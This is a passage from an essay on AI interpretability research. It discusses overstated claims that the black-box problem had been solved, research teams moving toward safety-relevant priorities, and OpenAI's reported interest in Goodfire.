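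Progress in interpretability is also easy to exaggerate. Sharkey and colleagues cite Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, which told the UK Parliament in 2023 that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. That same year, the OpenAI project could interpret 1.7% of the neurons it examined. If legislators had believed the firm, research meant to make AI safer would have helped persuade them that they needed fewer rules.

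Most interpretability research still shares this assumption as a motive, but fewer researchers now treat it as a rule. The DeepMind team gave it up after finding that better scores for sparse autoencoders didn't lead to better safety tools, and Anthropic's team now chooses much of its work by whether it is likely to help safety soon. The stronger version still appeals to people outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
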